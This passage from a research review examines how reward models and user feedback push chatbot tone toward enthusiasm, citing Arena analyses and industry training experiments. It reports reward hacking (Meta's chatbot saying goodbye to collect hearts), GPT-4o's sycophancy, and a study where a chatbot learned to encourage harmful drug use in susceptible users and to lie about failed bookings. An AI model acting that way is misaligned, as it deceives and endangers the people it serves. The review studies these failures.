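They also showed that if a reward is the sum of quality and independent noise, both normally distributed, the gain from optimisation is split between the two in proportion to their variances. If arousal takes the place of noise in the earlier example, it accounts for 4% of the reward gain when the spreads are equal and 31% once the spread of quality has fallen to 0.3. Quality still rises in both cases, but more slowly than the score. An additive reward therefore cannot explain a decline in quality by itself, and something else must make the high-scoring answers worse.

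Intensity itself may become unwelcome. Suppose considered approval equals q − 0.25a², so that people would on reflection prefer the old level of arousal, while the reward is still q + 0.2a. The table shows the average changes when quality has a spread of 0.3 and arousal has a spread of 1.

| β | Quality | Arousal | Reward | Considered approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.18 | +0.4 | +0.26 | +0.14 |
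| 0.2 | +0.45 | +1.0 | +0.65 | +0.20 |
| 0.1 | +0.90 | +2.0 | +1.30 | −0.10 |

Reward rises throughout, while approval rises and then falls below its starting point. Approval plotted against d has the same form as the curve Gao and colleagues fitted. They did not test whether arousal caused the decline they saw, and the match doesn't show that it did. If the spread of quality were still 1, approval would keep rising until β fell to 0.02.

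Later work has found over-optimisation beyond the original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that learn directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the accuracy of best-of-n selection on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as n grew. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the pattern remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

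More data also improves results only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a judge of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which increases by only about 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000. Their theory limits the gain to an amount proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence from the old policy, so a developer with little data should also keep the new policy close to the old one.

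These experiments use the judge's opinion as the true reward. More comparisons can correct a reward model that favours excited answers because it learned inaccurately from its data. But if the raters themselves favour excited answers, that preference is part of the true reward, and a drift toward intensity would register as an improvement.

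## What chat ratings show about emotional tone

Raters' votes can help settle whether they favour excited answers. Much of the public evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Researchers have sorted those answers by how cheerful, hostile or enthusiastic they sound. These categories mix valence and arousal.

### From votes to scores

The Arena ranks models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to its users' votes, which gives each model the score that best explains its wins and losses. A model can score highly by being right or by being pleasant to read, and the score alone doesn't show which.

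In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate the two by adding style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(sA − sB + γz)))

Here sA and sB are the two models' scores, z is the difference between their answers in a style feature, and γ is the weight voters give that feature. For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by the sum of their lengths. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models process) differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The regression estimates the scores and weights together, so if a model wins mainly by writing long answers, the regression attributes some of that success to length and gives the model a lower score.

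Besides length, Li and colleagues controlled for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Length mattered most by far. With these controls, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place on difficult prompts. The correction may go too far, since an answer can be longer because it explains more.

### Five tones

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* by LMArena, the organisation that ran the site, extended the method to emotional tone. LMArena had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each conversation and give the chatbot's side one of five labels. It instructed the model to judge only the chatbot's style and emotional expression, and to ignore the user's messages and any good or bad news in the subject matter. The study also counted emojis.

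The table gives the regression coefficients for the five tones. A higher number means that voters favoured the tone more.

| Tone | How the instructions defined it | Coefficient, controlling for length and formatting | Coefficient without those controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | Extremely enthusiastic, excited, very cheerful | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive | Friendly, supportive, slightly cheerful | 0.015 | 0.026 |
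| Neutral | Calm, factual, minimal emotion | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | Slightly dismissive, mildly critical, frustrated | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | Strongly dismissive, angry, sarcastic | −0.003 | 0.001 |

The coefficient for length was 0.238, about eight times the coefficient for a very positive tone. The coefficients for headings, lists and bold text were 0.029, 0.020 and 0.014. The coefficient for emojis was −0.004, so after accounting for the other variables in the regression, adding emojis had no effect on an answer's rating or slightly lowered it.

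LMArena also calculated how often answers in each tone beat answers in each other tone. Each row of the next table shows one tone's win rate against the tones in the column headings.

| | Very positive | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Very negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Very positive** | – | 55% | 64% | 78% | 57% |
| **Positive** | 45% | – | 59% | 71% | 60% |
| **Neutral** | 36% | 41% | – | 64% | 46% |
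| **Negative** | 22% | 29% | 36% | – | 35% |
| **Very negative** | 43% | 40% | 54% | 65% | – |

A very positive tone ranks first, followed by positive, very negative, neutral and negative, and each tone beats all those below it. The regression coefficients give the same order, with or without controls for length and formatting.

### Separating intensity from valence

Neither pleasantness nor intensity alone explains how voters rank answers. Very negative answers come third, ahead of calm ones, but would come last if voters cared only about pleasantness. Neutral answers beat mildly negative ones 64% of the time, even though a ranking based only on intensity would put neutral answers last.

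Four of the win rates allow a rough comparison of intensity and pleasantness. Among answers on the same side of neutral, very positive ones beat positive ones 55% of the time, and very negative ones beat negative ones 65% of the time. Among answers of about equal intensity, positive ones beat negative ones 71% of the time, and very positive ones beat very negative ones 57% of the time. Averaged on the log-odds scale that the Bradley-Terry formula uses, the more intense answer wins about 60% of the time and the more pleasant one about 64%, which suggests that both matter by similar amounts.

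The evidence that intensity has an effect separate from valence comes largely from the very negative answers. These are more intense than negative answers but less pleasant, and they still win 65% of the time. Very positive answers are both more pleasant and more excited than positive ones, so either difference could explain their 55% win rate.

### Doubts about the very negative answers

The study's example of a very negative answer is blunt and cold rather than agitated. A user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The chatbot correctly replies that this never happened, that nobody can transport a country, and that the question is nonsense. In the example of a negative answer, the chatbot complains about the wording of a riddle and then gets it wrong, concluding that a girl with one sister has seven. Voters who preferred the first kind of answer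 to the second might have been rewarding accuracy. Two examples can't show how common this is, but the study does not adjust its win rates for accuracy, length, or which models tend to write in which tone.

Some users also ask for abuse. A commentary published with a version of the study on Arena, as the site is now called, suggests that very negative answers win because of prompts such as "Roast me", where users prefer a chatbot that plays along to one that declines. Two other findings fit this explanation. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) analysed more than 7,500 conversations and found that people who wrote more toxic prompts gave higher ratings to toxic answers. And in a sample of 10,000 Arena comparisons from 2024, an automated judge found one answer more offensive than the other in only 70, but the more offensive answer won about 87%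 of those.

Some of these win rates may rest on few comparisons. LMArena does not report the counts, but it gives the rates to six decimal places, so some counts can be guessed. The rate for very negative against positive, 0.402597, is 31/77, and the rate for very negative against very positive, 0.430464, is 65/151. If those are the real counts, the 57% for very positive over very negative has a margin of error of about eight points and could be an even split. The 65% for very negative over negative is more reliable, because producing its decimals takes at least 673 comparisons.

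The real counts could be multiples of these fractions. But if very negative answers were paired with negative ones that much more often than with positive ones, the prompts had probably pushed both chatbots toward harshness. Raters who preferred the harsher answer in such a pair may have been favouring the chatbot that followed instructions.

The positive side of the table has fewer oddities, and its top label explicitly includes excitement, but that label also means encouraging and very cheerful. Neutral likewise means both calm and unemotional, and Arena comments that voters may find such answers disengaged. Very positive answers had a 64% win rate over neutral ones, which could be because voters liked arousal, pleasantness, effort or any combination of them.

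Controlling for length and formatting shrinks the advantage of a very positive tone over a neutral one but doesn't remove it. The gap between their coefficients is 0.088 when the regression includes only tone and emojis, and 0.054 with the added controls. So more than a third of the apparent preference for enthusiasm came from enthusiastic answers being longer and better laid out.

The size of the remaining preference depends on how LMArena scaled the labels, which the study doesn't explain. If the coefficients are ordinary log-odds, 0.054 corresponds to a win rate of only 51.4%, and other differences between the answers explain nearly all of the gap between the raw 64% win rate and an even 50%. If LMArena divided each feature by its spread, as analysts often do to make coefficients comparable, rare tones would get small coefficients even when they strongly affected the votes they appeared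 in. That scaling would also partly explain why length dominates, since two answers almost always differ in length.

### The same tone with different raters

Arena voters are a self-selected group who choose their own prompts and vote for their own reasons. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared them with the raters behind six other preference datasets. The researchers used a program to find how paired answers differed, rather than deciding in advance which features to test.

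The method first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then redescribes the difference using 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers discard the description if the results don't match the feature. Finally, a regression estimates how each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

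These few features predicted votes fairly well, achieving 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. The researchers had removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so taste could influence votes more than in the Arena as a whole.

Movva and colleagues compared a dozen features across data sets. One of them, an informal, expressive tone with jokes, exclamations and emojis, is close to expressed arousal. For each data set, they had a language model mark which answer showed more of this tone in 10,000 random pairs. Voters on the Arena strongly favoured it, as did users of the discussion site Reddit, whose votes on one another's comments form one of the data sets. Raters disliked it in HH-RLHF, a collection from Anthropic, and in PRISM, for which people from 75 countries discussed values and controversial subjects with chatbots. In PRISM it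 was the most disliked of the dozen features.

The two groups also had opposite preferences about positive and negative tone. Reddit users favoured answers that were critical and stressed bad consequences. Raters in Community Alignment, another collection of conversations about values, disliked such answers, and an optimistic framing that left out criticism raised an answer's win rate there by 12 percentage points.

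These reversals show that raters don't always reward expressive answers. Many PRISM participants were asked to raise subjects like abortion and religion, where a joke is more likely to offend than in a casual chat. People who enjoy exclamation marks in a recipe can reasonably mark them down in an answer that is supposed to summarise a dispute fairly. A developer who combines the Arena's votes with PRISM's ratings would be training on both preferences.

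The data sets differ in their instructions, raters, prompts and the models that wrote the answers, so the instructions alone may not explain the different results. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction for starting conversations about values, but still measured different things. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, which varied in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, so the answers differed in content but had a fairly consistent style. This gave raters little opportunity to express a preference about tone.

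*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) gives cleaner evidence that context matters, because it compares the same people in different conversations. It reanalysed 29,347 PRISM answers, comparing only answers to the same prompt. Length again had the most weight of the twelve features measured, which included positive sentiment and phrases of praise. An answer one standard deviation longer than the other answers scored 5.56 points higher out of 100. In conversations about controversial topics, the weight on length was 1.68 points greater and the penalty for sounding like a refusal was 1.18 points smaller. The study did not measure arousal, but if the subject changes how much people care about length, it could easily change how much they care about excitement.

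### How enthusiasm compares with other traits

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, asked a language model which of two answers showed more of each of 40 traits, then checked how often people had chosen that answer. They rank the traits by a measure called strength:

strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the two answers differ in the trait. The other term, κ, measures how much people's choices favour the trait beyond chance. It is 0 if the answer with more of the trait wins half the time and 1 if it always wins. Adding 1 to κ and halving the result gives the win rate.

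In 10,000 English conversations from the Arena, collected between June and August 2024, structured formatting was the trait most strongly linked to users' ratings, with a strength of 0.17. Verbosity followed at 0.16, factual correctness at 0.11, and examples and confidence at 0.10 each. By this measure, an enthusiastic tone hardly mattered, with a strength of 0.03.

But enthusiasm's strength is low mostly because answers differed in enthusiasm in only 18% of pairs, compared with 96% for verbosity. The table gives the win rates, converted from κ, for the pairs that did differ. MultiPref is a collection of ratings by recruited annotators, half of them experts.

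| The answer that is more… | Arena | MultiPref | PRISM | Arena pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured in format | 62% | 75% | 73% | 71% |
| Verbose | 58% | 68% | 64% | 96% |
| Enthusiastic | 59% | 73% | 56% | 18% |
| Emotionally expressive | 58% | 72% | 50% | 11% |
| Friendly | 53% | 71% | 62% | 36% |
| Casual | 60% | 60% | 35% | 12% |

On the Arena, the more enthusiastic of two answers won about as often as the longer of two answers. Developers therefore have reason to take the preference for enthusiasm seriously even though it is weak, since training can enlarge it.

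The table also helps explain what PRISM's participants disliked. They chose the more casual answer only 35% of the time, but leaned slightly toward the more enthusiastic one and were evenly split on emotional expression. Movva and colleagues' feature combines informality with exclamation and humour, so PRISM's participants probably disliked it more for its informality than for its excitement. The two analyses are not strictly comparable, because only Movva and colleagues held length constant.

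MultiPref's annotators had a stronger preference for enthusiasm (73%) than the Arena's volunteers (59%). This is some evidence against the idea that employing raters removes the bias, although the prompts and models also differed. Experts, however, had somewhat weaker style preferences than non-experts. For verbosity, the preference strength was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert ratings and 0.37 in both non-expert sets.

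These figures rely on labels from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Findeis and colleagues checked its labels against their own on 101 pairs, but only for ten traits, which did not include enthusiasm. When Gemini and the researchers both found a difference in factual correctness, they picked the same answer only 64% of the time, so correctness may not be the third most rewarded trait. The enthusiasm results also depend on which model does the labelling. Gemini's labels gave GPT-5 Chat a strength of 0.11 for enthusiasm relative to the older GPT-4o, while Claude Haiku 4.5's gave it 0.38 on the same prompts.

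Findeis and colleagues also compared models released over about a year, again relative to GPT-4o, and enthusiasm did not rise with each new version. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.36, Gemini 3 Pro 0.01 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.12. OpenAI's chat models went from 0.11 for GPT-5 to −0.14 for GPT-5.1 and −0.05 for GPT-5.3. Developers evidently can make a new version less enthusiastic than the last, whether or not the votes they collect favour enthusiasm.

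### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta went far in the other direction with Llama 4 Maverick, released on 5 April 2025. Meta's announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced in *Llama 4*, gave an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", enough for second place. Meta had optimised that version for conversation, but the model people could download was a different one, as Malik (2025) complained in *Meta Fudging Facts Again. This time about AI*.

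LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. It said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and it changed its rules. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the rules had not forbidden customised models, and Meta replied that it experimented with all kinds of versions.

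The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental model's answers as longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. Findeis and colleagues gave the public version the same prompts and compared the answers. The experimental version had a strength of 0.95 for enthusiasm. Since neither κ nor relevance can exceed 1, the answers must have differed in enthusiasm in at least 95% of pairs, and the experimental answer must have been more enthusiastic in at least 97% of those. The experimental version also scored 0.92 for both complimenting the user's question and friendliness, and 0.87 for expressing emotion.

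The model that its developer had customised to please people was more enthusiastic than its sibling almost every time, as the theory predicts. But this does not show that enthusiasm earned it the high rank. The model also differed in verbosity (with a strength of 0.97) and in its use of bold and italic text (0.96), and length has much more weight than tone in the Arena's own regressions. The experimental version lost places when LMArena controlled for length, formatting, emojis and tone, but LMArena controlled for them all together, so we can't tell how much tone contributed. It is also unclear whether Meta trained the model on people's votes or taught it a style that it expected them to like.

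Even if enthusiasm did help, voters were judging only a few answers from an anonymous model. Someone who enjoys one effusive reply may tire of them over time, as participants began to do during four weeks with a friendly chatbot.

### Measuring arousal itself

No published study appears to have scored the answers in preference pairs for arousal and tested whether people choose the more arousing one. Tone labels and measures of enthusiasm are proxies for arousal, but most of them would also score a contented answer as more positive than a flat one.

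*REGARD* (2026) measured arousal in chatbot answers without collecting votes on them. It had 19 models give their views on 500 subjects and used another model to score the answers from 0 to 1. Average arousal ranged from 0.34 to 0.58 across the models, while valence hardly varied. If models differ as much in ordinary conversation, existing preference data should contain many pairs that differ in arousal.

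However, YandexGPT, the model with the calmest answers in *REGARD*, also gave generic answers 55% of the time, while the two models with the most aroused answers almost never did. Arena voters dislike evasion. In Movva and colleagues' analysis, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect they found in the Arena data. A simple correlation between arousal and votes could therefore show calm answers losing even if the cause is their lack of content.

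Measurement error would have the opposite effect, making a real preference harder to detect. *VIBE* (2026) scored 15,678 model outputs for how favourable they were to their subject and, separately, for valence and arousal. Favourability correlated with valence at .76 but was not a usable proxy for arousal. Two automated scorers' ratings of the same outputs correlated at .95 for valence but only .42 for arousal. For human annotators, the figures were .80 and .50.

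Other studies have looked at arousal in the user. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) asked people how aroused they felt after talking to chatbots with eight different personality styles, but it didn't have them choose between replies. The nearest thing to a test against ratings comes from the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for chatbots that hold spoken conversations. *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020) explains that users could end a conversation at any time, and the system then invited them to rate from 1 to 5 how they felt about speaking with the chatbot again. *Viola* (2021), which describes one entry, compared those ratings with automated scores for the activation in users' voices, which is close to what psychologists call arousal.

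Arousal scores did not correlate with ratings, whether taken as the conversation's average, its highest or lowest point, or only from the last few turns. This is weak evidence against a strong link between felt arousal and ratings. The scores covered only twelve days, and valence and satisfaction scores did not correlate with ratings either, so the test may have been too weak to detect any link. A raised voice can also come from either a delighted user or a frustrated one repeatedly telling the chatbot to stop, and their opposite effects on the correlation would cancel out.

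## What happened when chat models were trained on reactions

Votes and ratings show which answers people favour, but a developer has to train a model on reactions to see how its replies change. Companies have done this with real users and published some of the results, but none scored the replies for arousal. Meta measured positive tone, while OpenAI described flattery and counted particular words. Anthropic came closest by measuring activity inside its model that corresponds to emotions, but its study did not isolate the effect of training on reactions.

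### Chai's reward for longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on the app's logs to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. Chai then had the chatbot generate four candidate replies and sent the user the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-n selection). The chatbot itself did not change, but conversations became up to 70% longer.

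In a 30-day test on new users, Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models. The first predicted whether the user would keep talking, the second whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and the third whether both would happen. The table shows the changes relative to using no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
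|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Training models with the reward for continuing a conversation lengthened conversations the most but increased the number of returning users the least. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that time spent is a poor guide to what people value.

Chai also asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. Choosing replies likely to get at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, but choosing replies likely to get four stars made no clear difference. Avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding the most impressive ones.

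Irvine and colleagues did not measure the chatbot's tone. They had trained it on novels because ordinary conversational data made it bland, so its writing may have been fairly dramatic even without a reward model.

### Meta's reward for hearts

Meta's experiment is more informative because it changed the chatbot itself and compared versions that differed only in how much the reward depended on hearts. Han and colleagues first built a reward model from a million examples. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's reply, and whether the reply had received a heart. Hearts are rare, so the researchers raised the share of examples with hearts to 10% to give the reward model enough positive examples. The model scored a reply with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time.

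However, it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. It also tended to score justified refusals low, because users seldom give refusals hearts. Han and colleagues therefore expected it to be useful mainly for tone and style.

They then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in the reward, while the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. During training, each version wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the one that scored best, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Meta then randomly assigned users of its chatbot to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

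| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in reply length | – | +1% | −2% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one. The first figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%, while the interval for the second is 19% to 37%. Both calculations treat every prompt as independent, although one person can send many, so the true uncertainty is greater. The larger increase would probably still be distinguishable from zero after correcting for this.

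The reward model's scores rose by 18% and 33%, somewhat more than the hearts did. Before the experiment, it had predicted changes in the rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot with a correlation of .95. But Meta hadn't trained those versions to raise its scores, and a reward model's predictions can become less reliable once a model is trained to maximise them.

Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages are changes in another reward model's scores rather than in user ratings, and they are hard to interpret because such scores have no natural zero. If the scores follow the usual Bradley-Terry scale, the gaps of 0.07 and 0.25 correspond to win rates of about 48% and 44% against the version trained without hearts.

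Han and colleagues generally found that predicted hearts and helpfulness went together, so the loss doesn't necessarily mean that warmth makes answers worse. They attribute the trade-off to limited optimisation, since effort used to raise one reward is unavailable for the others.

### More cheerful, and perhaps more excited

The most visible change the researchers saw in the replies was a "more positive and bubbly" tone. The replies also had more exclamation marks, and a sentiment classifier, a program that rates text as positive or negative, confirmed that they were more positive. Reply length barely changed, so the familiar preference for longer answers can't explain the extra hearts.

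A sentiment classifier measures valence, so the experiment provides direct evidence only that the chatbot's tone became more pleasant. Exclamation marks and the word "bubbly" suggest that arousal rose too, but some of the published examples only weakly support that inference. When a user expressed gratitude, the version trained without hearts replied "No worries, take care!" and wished them a wonderful rest of the day. A version trained on hearts replied "May you have a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity", then told the user to keep smiling. The second reply is warmer and more effusive, but each has two exclamation marks.

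Another reply that the reward model scored highly included the words "know you're loved". On Russell's circle, this tenderness is arguably closer to contentment than to excitement. Scoring the same replies with an existing arousal regressor would help determine how arousing they are.

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where warmth is often part of what users want. Some of the gain may therefore reflect considered approval. But a heart records an immediate reaction, and in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, the appeal of a friendlier chatbot faded with use.

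### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

Training on hearts also made the chatbot say "bye" more often and sometimes end conversations too early. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot partway through a conversation, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The version with the larger weight on hearts kept saying "Bye!" to a user who was typing gibberish.

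Messages containing "bye" receive twice as many hearts as average, probably because users often give a heart as they leave, but the reward model learned only that "bye" and hearts went together. The chatbot could then raise its score by saying goodbye itself, which is a clear case of reward hacking. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?", since a question invites the user to stay.

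Han and colleagues reported visible reward hacking only in the version with the larger weight on hearts, because the other version did not repeat its goodbyes. But the version with the smaller weight had already nearly tripled its use of "bye" and halved the number of questions it asked, so the hack seems to have grown gradually as the weight increased.

Goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts, however. The share of replies containing "bye" rose by 2.1 percentage points. If the additional goodbyes were as popular as the original ones, they would have raised the number of hearts by about 2%, out of a total increase of 28%. Many of them were premature, so they probably contributed less. The rest of the increase must have come from the warmer tone, other ways of closing a conversation, or changes that nobody measured.

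Chai's reward would have had the opposite effect on goodbyes, because it counted the last reply before a user left as a failure. A farewell would usually have scored badly, while a question or cliffhanger would usually have scored well. The choice of which reaction to reward therefore affects which emotional style a model learns. Rewarding hearts favoured warm endings, which wind a conversation down, while rewarding conversation length might favour suspense or argument, which keep people agitated enough to answer. The prediction about conversation length is untested, since Chai did not measure tone.

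To prevent the hack, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness. The model would then be rewarded for saying goodbye to a user who was leaving, but not for saying it in reply to a greeting.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Unlike Meta, which found its problem in a controlled test, OpenAI discovered a more serious one after releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

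OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which had made answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the training in more detail.

OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

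An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal lowers a flattering answer's score by 0.10 and the thumbs signal raises it by 0.15. A mixture of 80% primary signal and 20% thumbs signal still lowers the score by 0.05, but an equal mixture raises it by 0.025. A developer could move from the first mixture to the second without deciding to reward flattery, and optimisation would then strengthen the small preference for it.

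The evidence that thumbs data caused the change is weaker than Meta's evidence about hearts. OpenAI wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had likely amplified the shift, but called this an early assessment. Neither of OpenAI's explanations describes a version trained without the thumbs data, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from that data. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

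### What the tests missed

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations of model behaviour, which generally looked good, and tried the new version with a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update because the signals from users were positive, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

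A basic weakness of the user test was that its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also the source of the new reward signal. If training taught the model to win approval through flattery, the extra thumbs up would count as success in the test even though they were a symptom of the problem. Testing on real users can reveal a reward model's mistakes in predicting their reactions, but not whether something they react to favourably is bad for them.

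Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes New York Times reporting based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to the Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns but was overruled after tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder, also summarising the Times's reporting, adds that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success. But people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

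The episode provides strong evidence of sycophancy but only indirect evidence about arousal. OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering people, the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". Anger and impulsiveness suggest high arousal, but doubt need not involve any, and negative emotions include low-arousal ones such as sadness. In each case, the model went along with what the user already felt. Such a model might raise arousal by making an angry user angrier, or lower it by making a resigned user more resigned.

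The Times said the model validated users with "over-the-top language", which suggests that its own tone was also more intense. It was also "too eager to keep the conversation going", whereas Meta's chatbot had become too quick to end conversations.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. It also committed to blocking releases because of concerns about a model's behaviour, even when user tests look good.

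### Reactions from a vulnerable minority

Average results can also look good while a few users are badly served. Before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They had one language model play the users and give thumbs up or thumbs down, then repeatedly trained a small Llama 3 chatbot on those ratings.

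In one scenario, users told the chatbot about a strong desire to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. The chatbot at first gave safe advice. When all the users rewarded encouragement, it learned within a few rounds to encourage them. When only 2% did, it learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while still giving everyone else safe advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

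Countermeasures had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. In another scenario, the chatbot learned to tell users it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. When Williams and colleagues used an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking but tried to talk users out of travelling instead.

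The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful behaviour, so the experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, not how common they are. It also did not measure emotional tone, but the same process could plausibly make a chatbot intense with people who react to intensity and calm with everyone else.

Training on paid raters' ratings carries less of this risk. The chatbot usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

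### How the goblins spread

A habit can also spread well beyond the conversations where training rewarded it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit seemed harmless at first, but the creatures became more common in GPT-5.4.

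OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to an optional personality called Nerdy. Its instructions were to be playful and "passionately enthusiastic" about truth and knowledge. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same training problems. In 76.2% of the data sets examined, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin. OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as mentions increased with those instructions, they also increased without them, by nearly the same proportion.

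Later training could reinforce the habit. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for further training, and OpenAI found many answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins among the examples for GPT-5.5. A model trained on such answers produces more of them, and these can then be included in the next set of examples.

In Williams and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the chatbot behaved harmfully only towards the users who rewarded it. This may be because the other simulated users rated proper advice more highly, so training rewarded the chatbot for treating the two groups differently. Perhaps nothing in OpenAI's training penalised mentions of goblins in ordinary answers.

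OpenAI attributed the goblin habit to a reward designed to produce a personality, not to users' reactions, so the habit isn't evidence that people prefer goblins. But it shows how a slight stylistic bias in one reward can change a model's general manner. An enthusiastic tone could spread in the same way, but it would be harder to detect because there is no single word to search for, as there was with "goblin". OpenAI measured only the words, so it is unclear whether the Nerdy personality's enthusiasm spread with its vocabulary.

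OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered such mentions out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, so the company added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins in Codex, its programming tool.

### Feedback that favoured less drama

User feedback can also make a chatbot calmer. In March 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's most-used model, and *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) says the new version "directly reflects user feedback". 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less ‘cringe’* reports that the previous version could seem overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. The update was supposed to produce fewer overly dramatic responses.

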